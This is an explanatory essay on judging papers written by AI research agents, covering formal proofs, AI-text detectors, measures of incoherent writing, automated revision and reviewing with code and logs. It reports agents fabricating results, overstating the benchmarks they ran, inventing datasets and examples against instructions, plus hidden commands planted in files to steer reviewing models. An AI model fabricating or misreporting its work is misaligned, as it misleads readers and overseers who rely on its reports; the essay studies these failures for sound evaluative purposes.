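The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. And the agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But the reviewers' main objections are specific enough for other experts to check, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews. Two cases are too few to show how often agents write papers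 like these, but they are enough to show that a paper can have working code and honest results and still not be good research.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a stronger kind of executable content. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks the proof. Ding and colleagues describe this check as sound and deterministic, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs and gives the same result for everyone. To repeat it, an outsider needs the file and the right versions of Lean and its libraries, but no random seeds or tolerance. She should also make sure that the proof doesn't rely on placeholders or extra axioms.

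This grounds the formal theorem about as firmly as anything can. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem means the same as the sentence in the paper. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that $a - b$ is never negative. If the paper's prose makes the same claim about ordinary subtraction, the claim is false, even though the Lean proof is valid.

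A formal theorem can also be true because it applies to nothing. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. In a real paper, the impossible condition might be spread over several technical definitions and be much harder to notice. A model that keeps adjusting a statement until it finds one it can prove could end up with such a theorem by accident. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or interesting, which was the main problem with the two papers in the Kirgis study.

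These limits matter for the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, written by a model it had not made public. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The warning is sensible because a model can write a convincing prose proof that contains a false step, so a mathematician has to check the whole argument. When a result has a Lean proof, she can leave the proof to Lean and check whether the formal statement and its definitions match the theorem in the text, which is usually a much shorter job.

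## Can software recognise the problem from the text, and can revision repair it?

Lean can check a formal proof, but no program can check an ordinary paper in that way. An editor with thousands of submissions and no logs might want software that can identify papers with no work behind them from the text alone. Most of the available tools only estimate whether a language model wrote the text. A newer method measures how well the parts of a paper connect, which is closer to the problem, but it can't establish whether an experiment took place either.

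### How a token-level detector works

A token-level detector estimates from word probabilities whether a model wrote a text. It runs a language model over the text and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average surprise per token is the log-perplexity,

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the text $s$. If every token had a probability of one half, the log-perplexity would be 0.69. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, it would be 3.0. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has a lower log-perplexity than text by a person.

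This breaks down if the prompt was odd. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer, by GPT-4, is full of unlikely word combinations, so log-perplexity alone would suggest a human author. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related models. At each point in the text, it calculates how surprising one model's predictions are to the other, whatever word the writer chose. The average of these values is the log cross-perplexity, and the score is the ratio

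$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(s)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}(s)}.$$

The denominator estimates how surprising a machine's own choices would be at the same points. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a score of 0.73, so its denominator was about 3.0. Binoculars classifies any text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written, so its classification of this passage was correct.

Hans and colleagues reported that the detector Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. But it gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the range for machine text, because language models have largely memorised it. They explain that the score reflects how likely a language model would be to produce a text, which doesn't always show who wrote it.

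Other detectors work differently. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) relies on the tendency of small rewordings to make machine text less probable under the model that generated it. The company Pangram trains a classifier on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

None of these calculations depends on whether anyone ran an experiment. Replacing 84.6% with 74.6% in the invented paragraph about LeafSort-40 would hardly change its score. The score would also be the same if a lab had trained the network and measured exactly those numbers.

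The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in their original form. After a model had lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The detectors were arguably right, since a model had edited the text, but the research was a decade old and hadn't changed. A model's involvement can also be hidden with a "humaniser", a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors. After humanisers had reworked model-rewritten abstracts, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them.

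It is still useful to know who wrote a paper. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) argue in *SnapJudge* that even when the claims are correct, readers need to know how they were produced to assign credit, and that conferences can't enforce disclosure rules without reliable detection.

### How well detectors do on scientific text

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT was released. When set to flag 1% of human abstracts, Binoculars and three other public detectors missed more than two-thirds of each version's rewrites.

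They then trained their own detectors. A detector trained on rewrites by the version it was tested on caught almost all of them. One trained only on rewrites by earlier versions from the same company usually did well too, but it caught 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. These two versions differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Running all 23 specialised detectors together removed these gaps in detection but wrongly flagged about one human abstract in eight.

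Pangram made the opposite trade-off, flagging only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts but missing between 6.5% of the rewrites (for GPT-5) and 79.8% (for Muse-Glimmer). Pangram has since retired the version tested. In 2026, NeurIPS used Pangram to screen its position paper track and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. Position papers argue for a view and often report no experiments, so authorship may matter more for them than for results papers.

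Every rewrite in this test describes a real study, so even a perfect detector would have flagged thousands of abstracts of real research. But some of the rewrites did damage the content. Two people who read 80 of them found one that had dropped "weakly" from a reported increase and another that described a titration procedure the original never mentioned. A detector does not distinguish rewrites like these from faithful ones.

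Detection results depend heavily on the kind of text. In *Gen-Review* (2025), the detector Binoculars flagged every peer review that a model had written, but also some that people had submitted. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Binoculars caught 34% of texts that people had written with a model, while an open version of Pangram caught 94%.

Machine-written mathematics is even harder to detect. Huang and colleagues removed proofs from old papers and had models write replacements. At a setting that flags 0.1% of human passages, Binoculars also flagged about 0.1% of the proofs by leading models, which is no better than chance. Pangram 4 flagged 32.4% under its own labels. Huang and colleagues' own detector, which reads an image of the page instead of extracted text, caught about 92%. Machine-written proofs can therefore be detected, but detection doesn't show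 whether a proof is valid.

### What changes in writing style can show

Researchers can also estimate how much of a whole literature language models have touched, without judging any single paper. They look for excess vocabulary, words that have become more common than their earlier trend predicts. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) applied this method to 398,296 abstracts. The verb 시사하다 ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts from 2026, while its trend before 2023 predicted 5.3%. If language models caused the increase, they processed at least 16.1% of the 2026 abstracts, the difference between these figures. A larger set of words raised this minimum to 33.0%.

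As a check, Lee ran the single-word calculation on years before ChatGPT and got a false excess of at most 2.2 percentage points, so ordinary changes in vocabulary are unlikely to explain the result. But people also pick up words from models. Lee cites research by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", had become more common in podcasts and academic talks. Another study found that "delve" became less common in abstracts once it was widely known as a sign of ChatGPT, while less well-known markers kept rising.

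Changes in topic can look like changes in style. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 37,760 computational-linguistics papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Some words, such as "prompt", had become more common because the field's topics had changed. To isolate style, they had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 passages from older papers and checked which of the changes also appeared there. One was "utilize" replacing "use". A statistical model based on such features could only weakly tell which period a passage came from. Given one passage from each period, it would pick the later one about 65% of the time.

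They also asked 20 researchers to compare 200 original passages with the polished versions. On average, the researchers found the polished versions clearer and more exciting. In interviews afterwards, however, five of the 20 were generally negative about writing by language models. Miletić and Falk note that models often remove references when asked to improve a text. The same edit can therefore make a passage clearer but less well grounded.

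Excess vocabulary is good evidence that language models have been used to write or edit much of the literature, but it can't identify the papers with no real research behind them, because it also appears in papers that report real research. According to Lee, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 contained such vocabulary somewhere.

### Measuring the connections instead of the words

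*Science or Slop?* (Lee et al., 2026) looks at whole papers and measures scientific slop, the breaks in reasoning between a paper's parts, in six ways.

Two of the measures concern structure. "Cross-section references" counts the sections, figures, tables and other labelled objects that no other section refers to. In a paper with a coherent argument, the discussion usually refers to the table it depends on. "Macro redundancy" counts sentences that mostly repeat an earlier section word for word, as when a conclusion copies the abstract.

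Oh and colleagues assess a paper's argument by looking at its claims and citations. In their argument graph measure, one language model picks out the key claims in the introduction. For each claim, a second model then finds the sentence that most raises the probability of the claim's words. If that sentence comes after the claim, the paper makes the claim before giving the reader a reason to accept it. Another measure, citation isolation, counts sentences in the introduction and related-work section that cite one work without relating it to any other.

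The last group concerns what readers can inspect. "Figure exposition" checks whether the diagram of the method contains material that belongs in the text, such as experimental settings or praise for the results. "Evidence gap" checks whether papers with a results table also show at least one concrete example, such as an input with its output.

The score for each measure is the share of units with the fault:

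$$s_j = \frac{f_j}{n_j}.$$

For measure $j$, $n_j$ is the number of units counted in a paper, and $f_j$ is the number of those units with the fault. If a paper has 14 sections and labelled objects in total, and 5 of them are never referred to in any other section, its score for cross-section references is 5/14, or 0.36.

The combined score is calculated by averaging the scores within each group, then averaging the three group averages. Suppose the same paper scores 0.10 for redundancy, 0.50 for the argument graph, 0.40 for citation isolation, 0.33 for its figure and 1 for the evidence gap. The group averages are 0.23, 0.45 and 0.67, which give a combined score of 0.45. The evidence gap is always 0 or 1 for a single paper, so adding one example to this paper would lower its combined score by a sixth of a point, to 0.28.

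These are mostly sensible things to want from a paper, though some matter more than others. A legend in a diagram, for example, is hardly a failure of reasoning. None of the measures tests whether anything in a paper is true, so a wholly invented paper could score zero if it referred to all its tables, compared its fictitious sources with each other and included a made-up example.

### The test on 390 pairs of papers

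Oh and colleagues matched 390 generated papers with human-written ones. FARS, an automated system that runs experiments and writes them up, produced 143 of the generated papers. The other 247 were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, the conference for AI authors. Each human paper had appeared in the main track of a leading venue, and either dated from 2024 or earlier or had little text that Pangram attributed to a model. Where possible, it was the same type of paper as its generated match and addressed the same problem.

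The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of papers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It also shows how many generated papers each method flagged when set to flag 5% of the human-written ones.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | Generated papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | 90.5% | 64.8% |
| Figure exposition | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Citation isolation | 79.3% | 44.4% |
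| Evidence gap | 76.4% | 0% |
| Macro redundancy | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Argument graph | 58.6% | 15.9% |
| All six combined | 85.9% | 27.2% |
| Binoculars | 68.7% | 23.8% |

The combined score was much better than Binoculars at ranking pairs, but editors don't receive papers in matched pairs. At the stricter setting, the combined score flagged only slightly more generated papers than Binoculars did. Cross-section references alone did better than the combined score at both tasks. The combined score is a simple average, so it gives the argument graph, which was not much better than guessing, the same weight as the strongest measure.

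Such a mechanical count may work so well because a system that writes a paper section by section has no particular need to refer back to earlier sections. Part of the difference could also come from file formats. Oh and colleagues read the human papers from their LaTeX source, the file from which authors typeset a paper, but had to reconstruct 229 of the Agents4Science submissions from PDFs. For 18 papers available in both forms, the reconstruction recovered nearly as many headings as the source contained, but this check doesn't show whether the software missed any references between sections.

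A bigger difficulty is that all the human papers were good enough for a leading venue, while Agents4Science had rejected 199 of its 247 submissions. The measures may partly be separating strong papers from weak ones. A comparison with rejected human papers would help settle this.

Oh and colleagues' own analysis of ICLR submissions suggests that quality does play a part. They scored 1,177 submissions from 2017 to 2025, many written before ChatGPT existed, and converted each combined score into an estimated probability that a model had written the paper. This probability was 26% for papers with an average rating of 2 and 12% for those rated 9. In each of the nine years, rejected papers tended to have more slop than accepted ones. Binoculars and the other text detectors showed no such pattern.

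They take this as evidence that the measures capture weaknesses that reviewers already penalise, which seems right. But it also means a weak paper by a person looks somewhat like a generated one. The reviewers were judging manuscripts, so a link with their ratings doesn't show that papers with less slop are more truthful.

The test also covers a narrow range of papers. Most of the pairs are in computer science, and only 17 of the Agents4Science papers are in the life and health sciences. All the generated papers come from two sources, and papers from newer systems may differ. The test also judged answers only by how each paper had been produced. Nobody sorted the 390 generated papers into those with real results and those without, so the 90.5% is a success rate at identifying generated papers, not papers without real results.

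### How often would a flag be right?

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 submissions, 100 of which are generated. A test based on cross-section references would flag 65 of those and 45 of the 900 human papers. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.65}{0.10 \times 0.65 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.065}{0.110} \approx 59\%.$$

About four in ten accused authors would have written their own papers, and 35 generated papers would go undetected. If only 2% of submissions were generated, 21% of the flags would be correct. Most of GPT-5.1's flags on references in the tests by Kim and colleagues were wrong for the same reason.

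The real figure would probably be lower than 59%, because the 5% false-alarm rate comes from papers that leading venues had accepted, and most submissions to a selective conference are weaker than those. If the test flagged 15% of ordinary human-written submissions, only about a third of its flags would be correct.

A detector with very few false alarms avoids this problem. Pangram's false-alarm rate on the PNAS abstracts was 1 in 5,000, so almost all its flags would be right even if generated papers were rare. But a correct flag would only show that a model wrote the text, and the editor would still have to find out whether the research was real.

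A cross-section test would also be easy to defeat. Anyone who knew about it could tell a model to mention every table in some other section, and Oh and colleagues' repair experiment shows that this works well. The test is more defensible as a way to find places to check. If no other section uses Table 4, a reviewer can reasonably ask the authors what it is for, whether a person or a model wrote the paper.

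### Repairing the paper, or only its score

Oh and colleagues had the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, revise the generated papers for three rounds under several conditions. Three of these gave it no information about slop: a general request to improve the paper as a plain prompt, a general request in Claude Code, and an automated review to respond to. A fourth gave it a list of the detected faults with instructions for fixing them. The last was their own method, SciSlopHarness, which adds a check on every change.

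They then calculated how far the average score on each measure was from the human average, and added up the six distances.

| Revision | Total distance from human averages |
|---|---|
| None | 1.78 |
| General request, plain prompt | 1.68 |
| Response to an automated review | 1.48 |
| General request, Claude Code | 1.40 |
| List of faults | 2.31 |
| List of faults, with every change checked | 0.52 |

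General revision left most of the faults in place. Giving the model a list of the faults increased the total distance from human papers, because the model overcorrected and made some faults much rarer than they are in human papers. It lowered the scores without fixing the reasoning. In one conclusion, it added cross-references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which supported no particular claim. In another paper, it removed a repeated sentence along with the four citations in it.

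In the worst example, a paper had no concrete example of the model's behaviour, so the editor invented a physics question about a falling rubber ball, with answers and numbers. Nothing like it was in the manuscript or the project's records. The editor had been instructed not to invent an example and to state that none was available. The paper's score for the evidence gap nevertheless fell from 1 to 0, the best possible score. This resembles The AI Scientist's invented ablation tables, since in both cases a model filled a gap it had been told to address.

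SciSlopHarness first measures the paper and lists where the faults are. The editor then revises those places, but may leave a fault alone if the missing connection isn't needed. Finally, a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, compares each changed paragraph with the original manuscript and the available experiment records, and restores the old text if they don't support the change. In the paper with the invented rubber ball, this procedure added a statement that the claims rested only on aggregate results.

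With SciSlopHarness, the remaining distance was 63% smaller than with Claude Code, the best of the other methods. The comparison was uneven in some ways. For example, only SciSlopHarness could edit images, so the other methods couldn't improve their figure scores. Without that measure, the reduction would still be 62%. The scoring also counts an admitted evidence gap as half a fault, so part of the improvement comes from papers that acknowledge a gap instead of filling it. This is probably the right incentive, because admitting a gap is better than inventing an example.

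The scores seem to understate how much the check on each change matters. In a test with some components removed, revision without the check brought the papers even closer to the human averages. But in 23% of rounds it broke a rule meant to protect the content, such as the rule against losing a number or a citation, while the full procedure never broke one.

There are two reasons for caution about the result. Only the FARS papers came with the code that had produced their results, so for many of the others the checking model probably had little besides the manuscript to work from. And the only evidence that the reasoning improved is the six scores and some passages shown side by side. Oh and colleagues didn't ask outside reviewers to rate the revised papers, which would be the obvious next test.

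Even if such reviewers preferred the revised papers, the procedure would not correct false results. Its rules forbid changing any reported number, and the final check treats a missing number as a violation. These rules stop the editor from corrupting good results. But if a paper's numbers contradicted the evidence, as they did in most of the papers in *Into the Unknown*, the editor could connect them more clearly to the rest of the paper but could not correct or remove them.

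## What do reviewers miss when they see only the manuscript?

The model that checked revisions for Oh and colleagues often had little information besides the manuscript. Most peer reviewers are in the same position. In manuscript-only review, a person or model reads the paper but not the code, logs and result files behind it. In artifact-aware review, the reviewer also compares the paper with those files.

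### The same papers with and without their files

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of review to papers written by research agents. The Cornell team built ResearchArena, a minimal scaffold that gives an agent a field of computer science and short guidelines for each stage. The agent chooses an idea, runs experiments, writes the paper and revises its own work. Three agents each made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers at about $9 each. One agent was Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6. The others were Codex, which used GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code, which used K2.5. Newer models have since succeeded all three.

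The manuscript-only reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public service that scores papers from 0 to 10 on ICLR's scale. For the artifact-aware reviews, each of the three agents reviewed every paper, including its own. They could read the files but not change them, and had instructions to compare every number in the paper's tables with the results file. Two members of the team then examined each paper and its files themselves. They concentrated on integrity because whether a number matches the results file is easier to settle than whether a paper is novel.

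In reviews of the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers scored about as high as human ones. They averaged 5.45, while a sample of 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, weighted by the conference's acceptance rate, averaged 5.42. Every agent's average was lower in the artifact-aware reviews, and none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading venue. The best one averaged 6 from its three reviewers, whose guidelines required an 8 for acceptance.

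| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that don't match their artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers where plan and execution differ | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The last four rows come from the team's own inspection, which identified three failure modes. The first is fabricated results, a broad label for mismatches with the artifacts, such as a learning rate that differs from the one in the configuration file, and false references, such as a real source cited with the wrong details. The second is experiments too small to answer the question, such as a test on one small dataset with a single random seed. The third is a mismatch between plan and execution,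 as when an agent plans a baseline and never runs it.

Codex planned only 5.7 experiments per project on average and often described its work as a pilot study. Its papers mostly matched their files but didn't show much. Kimi Code planned 13.2 experiments and spent the least time on a project, 4.1 hours compared with Claude Code's 13.0. In one of its papers, on adapting image models to new conditions, it hard-coded the benchmark statistics and generated the results of each "run" by drawing random numbers around them. Someone who compared the paper only with the result files could have found a good match, but the code showed that the results were fabricated.

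Another Kimi Code paper, on privacy in compressed models, got 5.3 from the Stanford reviewer and 0 from each of the three agents that could see its files.

Claude Code sometimes exaggerated the work it had done. In a paper on compilers, it claimed to have tested 87 benchmarks, but the files supported only 20. This isn't obvious from the manuscript. The artifact-aware reviewers, who could also see the files, gave the paper an average of 5.33, only slightly below the 5.60 it got from the manuscript alone, even though their guidelines told them to reject any paper whose code didn't produce the claimed results.

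### How much of the drop is due to the files?

ResearchArena changed the reviewers as well as the evidence they saw, so the drop in scores doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the files. Reviewers differ a lot in strictness, and across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. If Kimi Code had been the only artifact-aware reviewer, Claude Code's papers would have averaged 6.2, higher than their manuscript-only score. Zhang and colleagues also didn't run artifact-aware review on any human papers, so we don't know how far those papers' scores would have fallen.

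The differences between fields are somewhat better evidence, because stricter reviewers should lower scores in every field by about the same amount. Codex's scores dropped by 0.02 points in fields where experiments run on CPUs and by 0.66 in fields that need GPUs. The drops were 0.43 and 1.12 for Kimi Code, and 0.74 and 0.92 for Claude Code. The team's explanation is that agents can write polished papers in established fields such as computer vision, but experiments there often fail because of memory limits or unstable training. If that is right, reviewing only the manuscript is most misleading in fields where experiments are hardest to run.

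A cleaner test keeps the reviewer the same and changes only the material it is given. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran such a test on projects by two research agents, Agent Laboratory and the template-free version of The AI Scientist. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for four faults: badly chosen benchmarks, leaks of test data into training, misused metrics and selective reporting of the best results. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had that fault.

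The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. It still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the fault, so its verdicts could help an editor decide where to look but couldn't justify a rejection.

Accuracy improved most for leaks of test data, rising from 45.5% to 80%. This is partly a result of the study's design. Leaks were rare in the agents' own work, so the team created them by editing the code and logs of existing projects, and the paper may have contained no trace of them. But a real leak can easily go unmentioned in a paper too.

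Luo and colleagues also observed a fault they hadn't planned for. In one experiment they randomly flipped 30% of the labels in a dataset, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 70% accuracy, but The AI Scientist reported 100% in one project. In that run and several others, the system had used only part of the dataset or invented a new one, and it didn't always disclose this in the paper. Without the code, a reviewer would have had no way to explain a perfect score on an unfamiliar dataset.

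### How good is a manuscript-only reviewer at its own job?

Automated reviewers also miss many faults that are visible in the manuscript. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics preprints, including sign flips, misquoted sources and percentages that add up to more than 100. The Stanford reviewer caught 40.7% of them, the best single language model caught 61.3%, and the team's own system, Skepthical, caught 70.6%. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 11.9%.

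This suggests that ResearchArena's manuscript-only scores were too high partly because the reviewer was mediocre. But evidence from outside the manuscript helped in this test too. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in the astrophysics preprints, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such lead on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature.

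The Stanford reviewer also barely distinguishes good human papers from bad ones. It gave the ICLR papers that the conference had accepted an average of 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The human reviewers' scores for the same papers differed by 1.52 points. The standard deviations of the Stanford scores were 0.59 and 0.75, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one is

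$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.59^2+0.75^2}}\right) \approx 60\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Claude Code's 5.45 lies between the two averages, which means very little when they are this close.

The comparison with human reviewers is a bit unfair, though, because the conference based its decisions on those same human scores. A new group of reviewers would have agreed with those decisions less. Lu and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2021 experiment in which two groups of reviewers judged the same submissions, and one group rejected 52% of the papers that the other accepted. Measured against the other group's decisions, that group's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%.

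The Stanford reviewer gives no verdict, so Zhang and colleagues classified each review as an acceptance or a rejection from its comments. By their classification, it would have accepted 76% of the accepted human papers and 52% of the rejected ones, a balanced accuracy of 62%, not far below the human figure. It would have accepted only 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with about 60% of typical ICLR submissions. Its comments on these papers were therefore less favourable than its scores.

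An LLM reviewer that can predict a conference's decisions may still fail to notice that no work took place. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that LLM reviewers have accepted papers with no experiments behind them.

### A generated paper at a workshop

Human reviewers have also approved a generated paper, though under unusual conditions. The AI Scientist's developers sent three manuscripts to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that didn't work. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the experiment. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were generated, but not which ones.

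One of the three, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the developers withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw any generated paper.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. Three typical submissions would have had a $1-0.3^3$, or 97%, chance of at least one acceptance, so one success in three attempts is a little worse than average. The developers' own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

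The workshop's reviewers also saw only papers that the developers had selected after checking the code. The result shows that a generated paper can satisfy workshop reviewers, but not whether they would have noticed one with no real research behind it. Reviewers at the main conferences have missed more obvious signs, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that they gave 8 out of 10 to some ICLR 2026 submissions with hallucinated citations.

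### A conference of AI authors and AI reviewers

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Agents4Science 2025, the conference for AI authors, also used AI reviewers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who didn't see the models' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

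The models disagreed about how good the papers were. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. On the papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5 differed from the expert by 0.91 points on average and Gemini by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human reviewer of the same paper suspected that the authors hadn't finished the experiments on all three datasets, or had reported only the positive results. An artifact-aware reviewer could have checked this in the logs.

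A high score from Gemini could also get a weak paper into the second round, since scores of 6, 3 and 3 average 4. The experts didn't read any papers below the cut-off, so the conference provides no evidence on whether the models rejected any good papers.

The models did find real mistakes. One found that a paper gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. All three flagged a mismatch between another paper's abstract and its contents, which named two different genes as the best predictor of how a disease would develop. A careful reader can find these contradictions from the manuscript alone.

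The organisers also ran a program that searched the web for every reference. It found no problems in about 44% of the submissions and flagged at least one reference in each of the others. Some of the flagged works may exist but be hard to find.

### What can venues ask for?

A checklist is the least demanding requirement. Agents4Science had two, one adapted from NeurIPS and one on how much of each stage the AI had done. In the second, authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. The organisers take this as a sign that better papers involved more human work. Some authors volunteered that their models had invented references or overstated results. But an author can tick "the results match the logs" in good faith without having opened the logs.

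Luo and colleagues want venues to require and audit the complete logs and code of any research done by an autonomous system. Requiring code would not be a big change in machine learning, since about three-quarters of the NeurIPS 2025 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified already came with code and data. Requiring logs would be a bigger change, but a reviewer could use them to find the 19 runs that an author left out.

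A log requirement would work better if it applied to every paper. If only authors who admit to using an agent have to submit logs, they have a good reason not to admit it. People who work by hand keep less complete records than an agent does, so a venue would have to accept some gaps in their logs.

Some computer-science conferences already run artifact evaluation, in which a separate committee tries to run the authors' code. This is voluntary and usually happens after acceptance, so it can't keep a bad paper out, though a similar check before the final decision could. The developers of the research system FARS had people check its papers against the code, logs and raw outputs. *FARS* (2026) reports that their 282 reviews found mismatches between code and paper, numbers nobody could trace and references that don't exist. The developers say that reviewers caught these faults reliably, but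 the reviews can't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

arXiv's solution was to rely on other people's reviewing. In *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that its computer-science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. Moderators had previously decided case by case, according to HKUST Library. arXiv blamed a flood of papers that language models had made quick to write, and described the change mostly as stricter enforcement of existing rules, 404 Media reported. Authors now have to send proof of successful peer review.

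The rule is reasonable for review articles because their evidence is the literature, which reviewers can look up. It doesn't apply to papers with new experimental results, where the missing evidence is in the files. If arXiv extended the rule to those papers, it would mostly rely on reviewers who see only the manuscript.

### Time, confidentiality and faked files

NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290. If comparing a paper with its files took one person two hours, checking every submission would take about 43,000 hours. Checking only the papers the conference was about to accept would take about 10,600 hours and catch the same faults in the papers that get published. Conferences already check references at this stage. The drawback of checking files this late is that a weak but honest paper may already have lost its place to an exaggerated one.

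Models could do some of the reading. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in the code, and one wrote that checking the code was the only thing the AI reviewers had done better than the human ones. These are individual comments, so they don't show how often AI reviewers find such discrepancies.

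Some reviewers apparently already use language models to write their reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by Pangram that flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Reviewers who use a model anyway could have it read the logs as well as the manuscript.

But giving a model the files creates a new way to cheat. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) warns that instruction files and code comments can contain hidden commands to the reviewing model, so the model should treat everything in them as untrusted. Agents4Science found two submissions that tried to manipulate its AI reviewers through the paper itself. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that models that see the files also disagree about what counts as a violation. A person should therefore confirm any finding that could lead to rejection.

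Confidentiality is a harder problem. A hospital can't send patient records to anonymous reviewers, and a company may refuse to share its code. Even ordinary logs often contain user names and file paths that reveal who wrote an anonymous submission, though software can remove most of the names. For restricted data, a venue could arrange for one trusted person to inspect the files where they are kept, or publish the paper with a note that nobody outside the lab has checked the data. A blanket exemption for confidential material would be a mistake, because anyone with something to hide could claim it.

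Someone who wants to deceive can also fake the logs. This takes more work than inventing a table, since the code, settings and running times all have to agree, but a model could do much of it. Requiring files is therefore a weak defence against determined fraud, though it works much better against the faults the ResearchArena team found, because the agents had left the evidence in their own folders.

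How much reviewers miss by not checking the artifacts depends on who or what wrote the papers. In ResearchArena, 5% of Codex's papers failed to match their artifacts, against 77% of Kimi Code's, and reviewers who see only manuscripts can't tell which kind of author they came from. At these rates, spending two hours checking each accepted paper seems worthwhile, at least when an agent ran the experiments. There is no comparable figure for human-written papers, so the case for checking all of them is weaker.

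Reviewers can't find some faults from the manuscript and files alone. One of Claude Code's papers, on how data-cleaning steps affect each other, closely resembled an earlier work, ShapleyPipe, but Claude Code didn't cite it or compare results with it. To notice this, a reviewer would have needed to know ShapleyPipe already or search for it.

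## How can each number and claim be tied to the work that produced it?

A reviewer who has an agent's files still has to work out which of thousands of entries a sentence in the paper refers to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this by hand for a sample of papers, then wrote a program that does part of this matching. Other developers try to avoid the search by recording each result's source as the agent works.

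### Real numbers in the wrong place

The sample came from *Into the Unknown*, whose organisers had released the agents' files. Two annotators, both members of the research team, labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. For each number, they saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the result files, and they could open other files. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable, meaning that a result file gave that value for the quantity the sentence described. Another 47 appeared in the files only as values for something else, and the annotators found no source for the remaining 6.

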